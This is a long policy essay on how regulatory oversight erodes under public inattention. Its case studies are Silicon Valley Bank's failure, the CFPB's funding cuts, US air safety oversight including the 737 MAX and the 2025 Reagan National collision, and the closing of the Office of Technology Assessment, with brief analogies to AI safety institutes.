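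Mid-sized banks had asked for a higher threshold for years. In 2015, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, urged the Senate to raise it. His bank had about $40 billion in assets and was approaching the threshold, and he said that banks like his did not present systemic risks.

Senator Elizabeth Warren campaigned loudly against the bill, and the Congressional Budget Office judged that it would slightly increase the chance of a large bank failing. The Senate still passed it by 67 votes to 31, with the support of 17 members of the Democratic caucus. Several of them faced re-election that autumn in states that Donald Trump had won. They seem to have judged that helping local banks would win votes and that helping larger ones would lose few, which would have been a much riskier bet eight years earlier.

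Congress let the Fed keep strict standards for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets if it saw a need. In October 2019 the Fed relaxed most of these standards, though it still had the legal power to keep them. One governor, Lael Brainard, dissented.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled during the technology boom, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds at very low interest rates. When the Fed raised rates in 2022 to fight inflation, those bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 for every $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4%.

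A bank can wait for its bonds to mature as long as depositors don't withdraw too much money. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money if they thought the bank might fail. By the end of 2022, the unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity of $16 billion. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

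Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own part in the failure. It first blamed the bank's board and managers, who had removed protection against rising interest rates, changed the assumptions in a risk model that gave unwelcome results, and gone most of a year without a chief risk officer. It also found that its own supervisors did not fully grasp how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did too little about the problems they did find. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

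In their fourth conclusion, the reviewers blamed the way the Fed had loosened its rules after the 2018 law, along with "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy", as quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In an ordinary case of drift, the number of Fed supervisors fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

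The review estimated that under the earlier, stricter liquidity rule, the bank would have been 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. That rule would have required the bank to respond months before the run. The looser rules also delayed the bank's first official stress test until 2024, and it failed before then. According to the review, stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

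American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed on the failure of Silicon Valley* accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but rejects the fourth conclusion. It argues that the third main cause was inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases, not the 2018 law that the Fed blamed. This objection has some merit. Michael Barr, who led the review, had become the Fed's head of supervision in July 2022 and favoured a tougher approach than his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who, according to KQED, had overseen the 2019 changes. The stress tests of those years also assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so the bank might well have passed one.

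Interest rates alone explain less than that account suggests, because every American bank faced the same ones and nearly all survived. Silicon Valley Bank differed in how badly it had prepared, and the purpose of supervision is to stop a badly prepared bank. The looser rules appear to have contributed to the failure, because they removed two or three occasions on which somebody would have had to act, and the bank's managers were not going to act on their own.

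Public attention returned immediately after one of the largest bank failures in American history. Law firms told their clients to expect stricter rules, as Arnold & Porter did in *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023). In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The banks fought the plan with lobbying and television advertisements. In September 2024 Barr offered to cut the increase for the largest banks roughly in half. Regulators had still not adopted the plan when Trump returned to office four months later, and the momentum for stricter rules had lasted less than two years.

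Campbell (2026), in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity*, reports that public citations by federal bank regulators fell steadily for ten years under both Democratic and Republican administrations. This trend proves little by itself, since banks may have behaved better in that time or regulators may have moved their criticism into private letters, but it is roughly what a slow erosion of oversight would look like.

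### A bureau with its own source of money

Most American agencies depend on a budget that Congress votes each year, so a hostile majority can weaken an agency by cutting its funding, without changing its legal powers. The designers of the CFPB tried to prevent this. The bureau's director asks the Fed for the money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Fed has to pay, up to a cap. Dodd-Frank set the cap at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs. The director also had a five-year term, and the president could dismiss them only for serious fault.

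For about fourteen years the funding worked as intended. House Republicans repeatedly tried and failed to bring the bureau into the yearly budget. Then a trade association of payday lenders argued in court that the Constitution did not allow an agency to draw money this way. An appeals court agreed in 2022, but in May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two. The Court held that it was enough for Congress to have passed a law naming the source and purpose of the money. By then the bureau had returned to consumers most of what would eventually be $21 billion (Duncan, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Funded*).

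The bureau had already shown two signs of weakness. In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, whom Trump had made acting director, requested no money from the Fed for that quarter because he thought the bureau's reserves were large enough. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss the director at will.

Trump did so in February 2025. The new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work and declined to ask the Fed for more money. The administration tried to dismiss up to 90% of employees, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026), but the employees' union sued and won an injunction. In July 2025 Congress lowered the funding cap from 12% to 6.5%, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a January report by GAO, Congress's audit office. This cut the most the bureau could request from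 about $820 million a year to about $445 million. The change was part of a large tax and spending bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

The Justice Department then argued that the bureau had no money to request. Dodd-Frank funds the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings", which the department took to mean profits, and the Fed had been running at a loss since 2022 because of the same rise in interest rates that had ruined Silicon Valley Bank. More than 20 state attorneys general sued the administration in December 2025, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), and won in September 2026. Two other judges had ruled similarly, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026). The policy almost shut the bureau in 2025, according to Law360's *Ore.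 Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

The bureau survived, but it does much less. The figures below come mainly from GAO's second *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* report, published on 1 December 2026. The average for enforcement cases comes from *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026), and the examination figures come from *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026).

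| | Before 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,748 (January 2025) | 1,069 (July 2026) |
| New enforcement cases | about 29 a year | 1 between April 2025 and October 2026 |
| Companies selected for examination | about 140 a year | about 70 in 2026 |
| Funding cap, as a share of the Fed's adjusted 2009 expenses | 12% | 6.5% |

The bureau also closed 83% of the examinations under way and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It still wants to cut its workforce by two-thirds. Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026) reports that the bureau and its union agreed in July to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director. The nominee, Brian Johnson, is an executive at Capital One, a bank that the bureau sued in January 2025 before dropping the lawsuit six weeks later. A Senate committee approved him 13 to 11, according to Reuters' *US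 Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026).

Examinations have changed in character as well as number. Gillison's sources said more than half of those in spring 2026 ended in an "expedited review", meaning examiners found at most minor lapses. Such reviews used to be rare, because the bureau examines the companies it considers riskiest. Examiners must now recite a "humility pledge" to the companies they inspect, and a senior colleague warned them of "most unpleasant" consequences for being too aggressive.

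The administration has given reasons for these actions. Vought told legislators that he wanted supervision to do "as little damage as possible", and his officials say that heavy oversight raises the cost of lending. In a letter printed with GAO's January report, the bureau's chief legal officer accused earlier leaders of extracting penalties from companies they disliked, such as payday lenders, and of taking away loans that some customers needed. A regulator can cut off such loans, because a lender that expects a fine may stop serving the riskiest borrowers, who then have no better place to borrow.

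That argument supports narrower rules and fewer examinations, but it is harder to apply to some of what the bureau did. In 2024 the bureau found that Navy Federal Credit Union, which serves military families, had charged overdraft fees to people who had enough money in their accounts, and ordered it to refund $80.2 million. In July 2025 the bureau cancelled the order, although doing so gives no future borrower access to credit. According to Legum and colleagues, who are strongly critical of the administration, Navy Federal has paid none of the refunds.

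### What the funding protected

Separate funding protected the CFPB from the small yearly budget cuts its designers feared Congress would make. It also gave opponents of the shutdown a legal recourse that the designers may not have foreseen. Because the law requires the Fed to pay what the bureau needs, opponents could ask a judge to enforce that duty, which would have been much harder if Congress had voted the bureau less money.

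The CFPB's funding formula gave the bureau no protection against a majority willing to change the formula. The lower cap is likely to last longer than any one director's decisions. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization funding cuts and litigation* (2026) calls it "a durable constraint" and notes that the bureau's legal authority has not changed.

It also did not protect the bureau from its own leadership. A director who does not want to bring cases can leave the money unspent, and no court is likely to order examiners to be more thorough. The judges stopped mass dismissals and kept the money available, but staff still fell by almost 40% through retirements and voluntary departures. The director's fixed term might have prevented this, but Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra in February 2025. Chopra would otherwise have served until October 2026.

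The administration announced that it wanted to abolish the bureau, newspapers covered the fight for nearly two years, and organised opponents resisted, so the attack cannot simply be attributed to public inattention. Some of those opponents were union members who stood to lose their jobs. Inattention matters more for the bureau's remaining work. GAO asked the bureau about trends in its supervision and got no answer, so Congress and the public know little about how examinations have changed. Mass layoffs led to a lawsuit within days, but the softer examinations became public only because a few people described them to a reporter.

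## Air safety in the United States

Bank examinations can grow less strict for years without outsiders noticing, but an airliner crash makes the news within minutes, and a federal agency investigates every one. American air safety improved for decades while most passengers gave it little thought, which is good evidence that oversight can survive public inattention. But the people watching for crashes also failed to notice that the government's process for approving new aircraft had seriously weakened.

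### The long fall in accidents

From 1968 to 1977, about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. From 2018 to 2022, it was one for every 13.7 million, according to a 2024 study by Arnold Barnett of MIT and a co-author. On US airlines, two passengers died in accidents between February 2009 and January 2025, out of more than ten billion boardings.

Few voters think about air safety in a year without a major crash, but several organised groups do. Pilots and flight attendants share the passengers' risk and have strong unions. Members of Congress also share that risk, because they fly home most weeks. Airlines lose customers after a crash, sometimes even when the plane was a competitor's. In the late 1990s, airlines joined manufacturers, unions and the government in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which searches flight data for hazards. The government credits the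 team with helping to cut the risk of death by 83% in ten years.

Air safety is an easier case for oversight than most because an airline that takes deadly risks endangers its own staff and customers. A bank's managers can profit for years from a risk that falls mainly on other people, and so could an AI developer whose model helps a stranger make a weapon. Better engines, simulators and cockpit alarms also prevented accidents, so the improvement in air safety is not all due to regulators.

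### A rule-maker and an investigator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, approves aircraft, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control. It has more than 40,000 employees. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the model for some proposed AI incident investigators, has about 400. It investigates every civil aviation accident, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order the FAA or an airline to make them.

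Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, so an investigation could embarrass the investigators' own department. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 moved the board out of the department because Congress reasoned that no agency could do this work "unless it is totally separate and independent", as quoted in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. These protections did not prevent the White House from dismissing the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

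The National Transportation Safety Board's lack of regulatory power may have helped it last. Its recommendations cost airlines nothing until someone else acts on them, so the industry has less reason to attack the board than to attack the Federal Aviation Administration.

### What happens to a recommendation

At the end of a major investigation, the board's members vote in public on the cause and on a list of recommendations. Each recommendation is for a specific action by a named organisation. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations sent to the department and give reasons for any refusal.

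The board then grades the answer. The grades in NTSB's *Status Definitions* range from "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action", for a recipient who did more than the board had envisioned, to "Closed—Unacceptable Action". A recommendation can also stay open for years with an acceptable or unacceptable response. The grades go into a public database, and a law reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) requires the board to report the responses to Congress every year.

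Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has closed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These rates vary so little that they are probably running totals, which barely change after one bad year. If recipients had refused all 125 recommendations that the NTSB closed in 2025, the overall rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

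Single-year figures are more informative. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptable rate of 90%. For the FAA alone, it closed nine as acceptable and six as unacceptable, and another 60 remained open with responses the board considered unacceptable. Each recommendation also counts equally in these figures, whether it calls for rewording a manual or installing a new device on thousands of aircraft.

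An agency that refuses a recommendation leaves a dated public record, which reporters and bereaved families can find after the next crash. That gives officials a reason to comply even when nobody is paying attention. The pressure is weaker for a hazard that has not yet killed anyone.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 an airliner crew misunderstood their instructions for approaching Washington's Dulles airport and flew into a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

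The FAA had learned that pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 it arranged for NASA to collect the reports instead. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and analysts remove their names before sharing what they learn. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

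Voluntary reports give safety specialists evidence of hazards in years without crashes. They cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file them. Someone with authority also still has to act on the reports.

### The families of flight 3407

On 12 February 2009, Continental Connection flight 3407, operated by the regional airline Colgan Air, was approaching Buffalo, New York. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. The crash killed all 49 people on board and a man in his house.

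The victims' relatives organised and lobbied Congress, which passed an airline safety law in August 2010. The law required co-pilots to qualify for the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, though military pilots and graduates of approved courses can qualify with fewer. Co-pilots had previously needed 250 hours (Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, *Schumer Renews Push to Protect and Keep Critical Aviation Safety Regulations*). The law's other reforms included better pilot records, training in recovering from a loss of control, and stricter limits on working hours, according to the main US pilots' union (ALPA, 2026).

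The families then had to defend the law while the FAA turned it into rules. *Flight 3407 Families Take on The Airline Lobby* (Gavett, 2011) reports that at least 44 airline lobbyists met government officials in July and August 2011. The FAA estimated that its new rules would cost $1.25 billion over ten years, while the industry cited a consultant's estimate of $19.64 billion. Kevin Kuwik, whose girlfriend had died in the crash, said of the airlines, "They're just trying to outlast everybody." The FAA issued its rule on pilot fatigue that December but exempted cargo airlines.

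The families of those killed on Flight 3407 kept up their campaign for as long as airlines sought to loosen the rules. On 1 August 2022, the day the FAA dedicated a plaque to them at its headquarters, they went to the Capitol to defend the law, according to AviationPros' *After 50 Died in Clarence, Flight 3407 Families Made Flying Safer*. Republic Airways had asked to hire co-pilots from its own training programme with 750 flight hours, and the FAA refused. SkyWest, another regional airline, sought to operate some flights under lower standards, WGRZ reported. Representative Sam Graves, who wanted to loosen the 1,500-hour rule, said that Congress had acted on emotion. John Kausner, whose daughter Ellyce died on the flight, said, "For me, it was emotional. I lost my daughter," as quoted in AviationPros' *Flight 3407 Families Renew Fight to Preserve Aviation Safety Measures*. Congress left the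 rule in place when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024.

The next threat came from Bryan Bedford, who had sought the exemption as Republic's chief executive and became head of the FAA in 2025. During Bedford's nomination, Schumer warned in a letter that he could erode the rule without repealing it, because the 2010 law lets the administrator count some academic training towards the 1,500 hours. Few people would notice such a change, but in *Group Cites Past Efforts to Weaken Pilot Training Requirements*, Families of Continental Flight 3407 had already pointed to Bedford's record. The families also met the new transportation secretary, as they had met each of his predecessors since the crash, according to Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Schumer, Standing WITH Flight 3407 Families*.

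As Mancur Olson's theory predicts, millions of passengers left this work to others. The victims' relatives had an enormous stake, although not a financial one, and were few enough to know one another. The airline's passenger list identified almost all the victims, and a 1996 law requires the NTSB to assist families after a crash. Many relatives lived around Buffalo, and a local newspaper and the area's members of Congress took up their cause.

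The families of crash victims became a concentrated interest on the public's side, with the wealthier pilots' union as an ally. The union also has a financial motive, because a rule that makes qualified pilots scarce helps raise their pay. Victims of other technologies may find it harder to organise. People rejected by a faulty hiring program, for example, may never learn that the program was at fault or who else it rejected.

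### Does the 1,500-hour rule improve safety?

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand credited the 1,500-hour rule with ending fatal airline accidents in the United States, according to AVweb's *1,500-Hour Rule Relaxation Oppposed*. Supporters point out that regional airlines had several fatal crashes in the six years before 2009 and then almost none for nearly 16 years. More hours also give pilots more chances to encounter bad weather and equipment faults before they carry passengers.

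Both pilots of flight 3407 already had more than 1,500 flight hours. The captain had 3,379 and the co-pilot 2,244, but only 111 of the captain's hours were in command of that type of aircraft, which suggests that relevant training mattered more than total time. The NTSB did not recommend a 1,500-hour minimum after the crash. The 1,500-hour requirement took effect only in 2013, after US passenger airlines had gone four years without another fatal crash.

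European airlines, which can hire co-pilots with a few hundred hours of structured training, also have an excellent safety record. In the United States, the Pilot Source Study, by researchers at university flight schools, found that new regional pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer did at least as well in airline training as those with more. Such schools benefit from the exceptions for graduates, so they have an interest in the result, and the finding concerns performance in training, not safety in service.

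Airlines also blame the rule for a shortage of pilots. The Franklin News-Post reported in 2022 that others say the airlines helped create the shortage. If the rule causes small towns to lose flights, some travellers will drive instead, which is much more dangerous per mile.

The 2010 law as a whole probably made flying safer, because its training and fatigue rules directly addressed problems that investigators had found. The evidence for the 1,500-hour minimum is weaker. The families have kept that minimum in force for more than a decade, but this does not show that it is a good rule, because the same kind of pressure can also prevent a poor rule from being corrected.

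### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft model, the FAA must certify that its design meets safety standards. The agency has long let some of a manufacturer's engineers approve parts of the work on its behalf. It used to appoint and supervise these engineers individually, but in 2005 it adopted a system that let manufacturers choose and manage them. An FAA official told The New York Times that by 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work.

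There are good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than outsiders can, and many approvals are routine. In 2019 the FAA's acting head said the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But an engineer who acts for the government while working for Boeing has to worry about pleasing both.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA, and the agency let the company leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals.

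In October 2018 Congress pushed the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. Boeing and other manufacturers had lobbied for the provisions, which took up a few paragraphs of a 463-page law. The Senate passed the law 93 to 6, and President Trump signed it on 5 October. Twenty-four days later, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft the year before, so the law did not cause the crash. But its passage shows how little resistance there was to loosening oversight further while the American safety record was so good.

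After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for a similar reason, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The United States grounded the model three days later, after most other countries had done so.

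The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its investigation in September 2020. It blamed mistaken engineering assumptions at Boeing, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, long enough to be catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other Boeing designs.

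That January, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary had reached the milder conclusion that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was sound in principle. Both conclusions can be true, because officials can follow a procedure that doesn't give them the facts they need.

In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA power to approve the company engineers who act on its behalf, required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and banned them from pressuring those engineers. Relatives of the Ethiopian Airlines victims had campaigned for reform, much as the Colgan families had a decade earlier.

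The new law did not fix all of the problems with the FAA's oversight. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have secured the panel. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing, and found that ineffective FAA inspections had contributed. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final safety checks on new aircraft that the agency had taken back after the crashes.

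### Why people watching for crashes missed it

Accident investigators work from wreckage, so a weak design review gives them nothing to investigate until an aircraft fails. NASA's reporting system could not fill the gap, because pilots cannot report concerns about software they don't know exists. The families of the Colgan crash victims were paying close attention, but to pilot training and fatigue.

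Accident figures gave no warning either. If a country averages one fatal airline crash every ten years and worse oversight doubles the risk, the chance of five years without a crash falls only from 61% to 37%. Five years without a crash would therefore be poor evidence that oversight was still working, although the public and Congress are likely to treat it as proof.

Some specialists saw the problem. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's supervision of delegated work in 2011 and 2015. In 2014 the NTSB found that the FAA's failure to catch a design flaw had contributed to a battery fire on a parked Boeing 787. None of these warnings followed a crash that killed many people, and no group like the Colgan families took up the subject until after the MAX disasters.

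### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was flying a route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter that stayed below the route's 200-foot limit could still pass only about 75 feet under a landing jet. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's analysis, which describes years of warnings.

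| When | Warning | FAA's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 onwards | After a near collision in the same place, controllers proposed moving or closing the route | Kept the route; controllers recalled no explanation |
| Before 2025 | Controllers proposed marking danger spots on helicopter charts | Refused, saying that such markings were for traffic on the ground |
| 2018 to early 2025 | Radar data contained 348 cases of helicopters and aeroplanes within 500 feet of each other | Did not use the data to track such encounters |
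| 2022 to 2025 | Software flagged 874 possible risks around the airport | Classed none as a near collision |
| 2023 | Regional controllers asked for fewer arrivals per hour | Denied without feedback; a manager said the request was "too political" to pass on |

The FAA also had to review its helicopter routes every year, but it could not produce records of any reviews for Washington. Arrivals at Reagan National are sensitive because members of Congress use the airport to fly home. In 2024 Congress added five daily round trips there, over the objections of senators from Virginia and Maryland.

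The collision differed from the 737 MAX failure in that controllers and pilots had told the FAA about the helicopters, whereas Boeing had kept important facts from the agency. Part of the trouble was that the FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety. Congress removed much the same conflict from accident investigation in 1974. Some staff also feared retaliation, and one air traffic safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final.

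After a 2019 collision between sightseeing aircraft in Alaska, the NTSB also recommended that the FAA require some small commercial operators to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In November 2024 the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate. The proposal would not have covered the airliner that crashed ten weeks later, but in a simulation, a similar system gave the jet's pilots their first alert 59 seconds before the collision, instead of about 19. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes, followed by the agency's failures to review the route and to act on recommendations. The board also blamed the helicopter crew, the control tower and the Army.

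### What changed afterwards

In March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of the route whenever jets were using the runway whose flight path it passed under. Within days the FAA removed that stretch from its charts altogether. Controllers had been asking for much the same thing for 12 years. The NTSB rated the FAA's response as exceeding its recommendation. Controllers are also no longer allowed to rely only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft around the airport, according to *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (Funk, 2026).

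Broader changes have taken longer. The NTSB's final report made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, and by September 2026 the board was dissatisfied with the response to a third of the FAA recommendations. The Senate and House passed competing bills, and *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in July the board was still pressing them to agree. The victims' families made repeated trips to the Capitol. The flight attendants' union joined them there in November (Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, *For the Families of 5342 and All of Us Making Aviation Fly*, 2026).

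On 7 December 2026 the leaders of four congressional committees announced a compromise that would require civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace to carry ADS-B In, except on special high-security missions (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives the deadline as 2031. When the compromise was announced, neither chamber had voted on it, and its sponsors expected to attach it to a large year-end bill. If it passes, airlines and the armed forces will have about five years to comply or seek changes, and the families will have to keep watching for at least that long.

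## Small advisory offices: which were closed and which survived

The National Transportation Safety Board can count on crash victims' families and pilots' unions to press for many of the changes it recommends. Most expert bodies without legal power have far fewer allies. AI safety institutes, including the renamed ones in Britain and the United States, also lack legal power. Older advisory offices give some idea of what could happen to them over decades.

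### The Office of Technology Assessment

Around 1970, members of the US Congress often had to vote on technical projects knowing only what the government departments proposing them had said. Representative Charles Mosher complained in a 1972 debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". That October, Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to identify the good and bad effects of new technologies early.

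Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on OTA's board and chose its director. Committee chairs requested most of its studies. Staff and outside experts spent 18 months or more on a full report, which set out the options and the case for each without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 publications in 23 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

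The Office of Technology Assessment's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors and temporary staff brought the total to around 200. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* puts the office's last budget at $37 million in 2019 prices. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, received $125 million, and the Government Accountability Office, which does audits, received $589 million.

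Critics at first saw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as a tool of Senator Edward Kennedy. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, worked for committees of both parties and refused to endorse bills. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber explains this strategy by the structure of Congress. An expert in a government department has one political master and can do well by supporting that master's policies. OTA depended on two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees, so taking sides would have pleased some of them and made enemies of the rest. By 1991, members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, according to a joint project of two Washington think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal.

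OTA was accused of bias despite its neutrality. In a 1984 paper, it doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles could work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the project. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it, although Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defence. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". An AI institute could face similar accusations if it found dangers in a model its government was proud of.

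### How Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government spending, including spending on Congress. In March 1995 Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the subcommittee that set the budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), said he intended to end the office's funding (AIP, *On the Edge*, 1995). Critics argued that OTA's reports often came too late to affect decisions and that other agencies did similar work. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the House bill, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said Congress no longer needed it.

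Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed keeping a smaller version of OTA within the Congressional Research Service. According to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), the House voted for the transfer and set aside $15 million. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that a merger would damage the research service. Senator Ernest Hollings then proposed an amendment to keep OTA open, but the Senate rejected it 54 to 45, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed to end the office. It closed on 29 September, six months after Mack's announcement. Houghton thanked its staff on behalf of all members of the House (*In Memoriam*, 1995).

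The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did meet opposition, and Hollings's amendment would have survived if five senators had changed their votes. But the objections came mainly from people who had used OTA's work. A New York Times article reproduced in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* described the office as "little known to the public". The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* quotes Robert Filner, a former congressman, as later saying that the Republican Speaker, Newt Gingrich, had to cut something and that OTA "didn't have much political support".

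Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) draws on Bimber's work to argue that neutrality left the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with few enemies but no constituency. Bimber also noted that OTA's part in making policy was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills, and Congress would struggle to write a budget without it. The Congressional Research Service helps every member's office. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, and the Democrats in those posts lost them when Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995.

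Being less neutral and winning one party's backing seems unlikely to have saved OTA, though the Cato Unbound essay suggests it might have. The Democrats were the party most likely to adopt it, but they had just lost control of Congress, and an office allied with them would have been an even easier target. OTA might have gained more from doing routine work that every member needed, whichever party was in charge.

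### Thirty years of attempts to reopen it

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the 1972 law that created it. The office still legally exists and has a duty to warn Congress about new technologies, but it has no staff. Reviving it would require money and a new board, but no new law to define its job.

Every attempt to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) has failed. A bill that Representative Rush Holt introduced in 2001 to give OTA $20 million a year had 87 cosponsors. He tried again in 2003 with 65 cosponsors. Supporters then asked for less, but the House rejected five amendments to restart the office between 2011 and 2018, most of them for $2.5 million. One lost 179 to 223 in 2016. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, according to Capitol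 Hill Citizen (2025).

One obstacle to reopening OTA is that Congress has found a partial substitute in GAO. It asked GAO to try a technology assessment in 2002, and GAO had published 16 by April 2020. OTA had produced around 50 publications a year, though many were shorter papers. In 2019 GAO set up a larger science team, with plans for up to 140 staff. The National Academy of Public Administration studied Congress's need for technical advice that year but did not evaluate reopening OTA, because Congress had spent nearly two decades giving the work to GAO.

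The inertia that Baumgartner and colleagues found in Congress can protect a working agency, but the OTA has been closed since 1995, so inertia now helps keep it closed.

Congress may also have adjusted to having less advice. In 1997 and 1998 it requested 59 studies from the National Academies, an independent scientific body, compared with about 22 in a typical two-year period. By 2001 and 2002 the number had fallen back to normal. Perhaps Congress stopped missing the reports it used to get, or perhaps it found the Academies' studies unsuitable because they took about 18 months and each needed a separate contract.

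### Speaking for people who cannot vote

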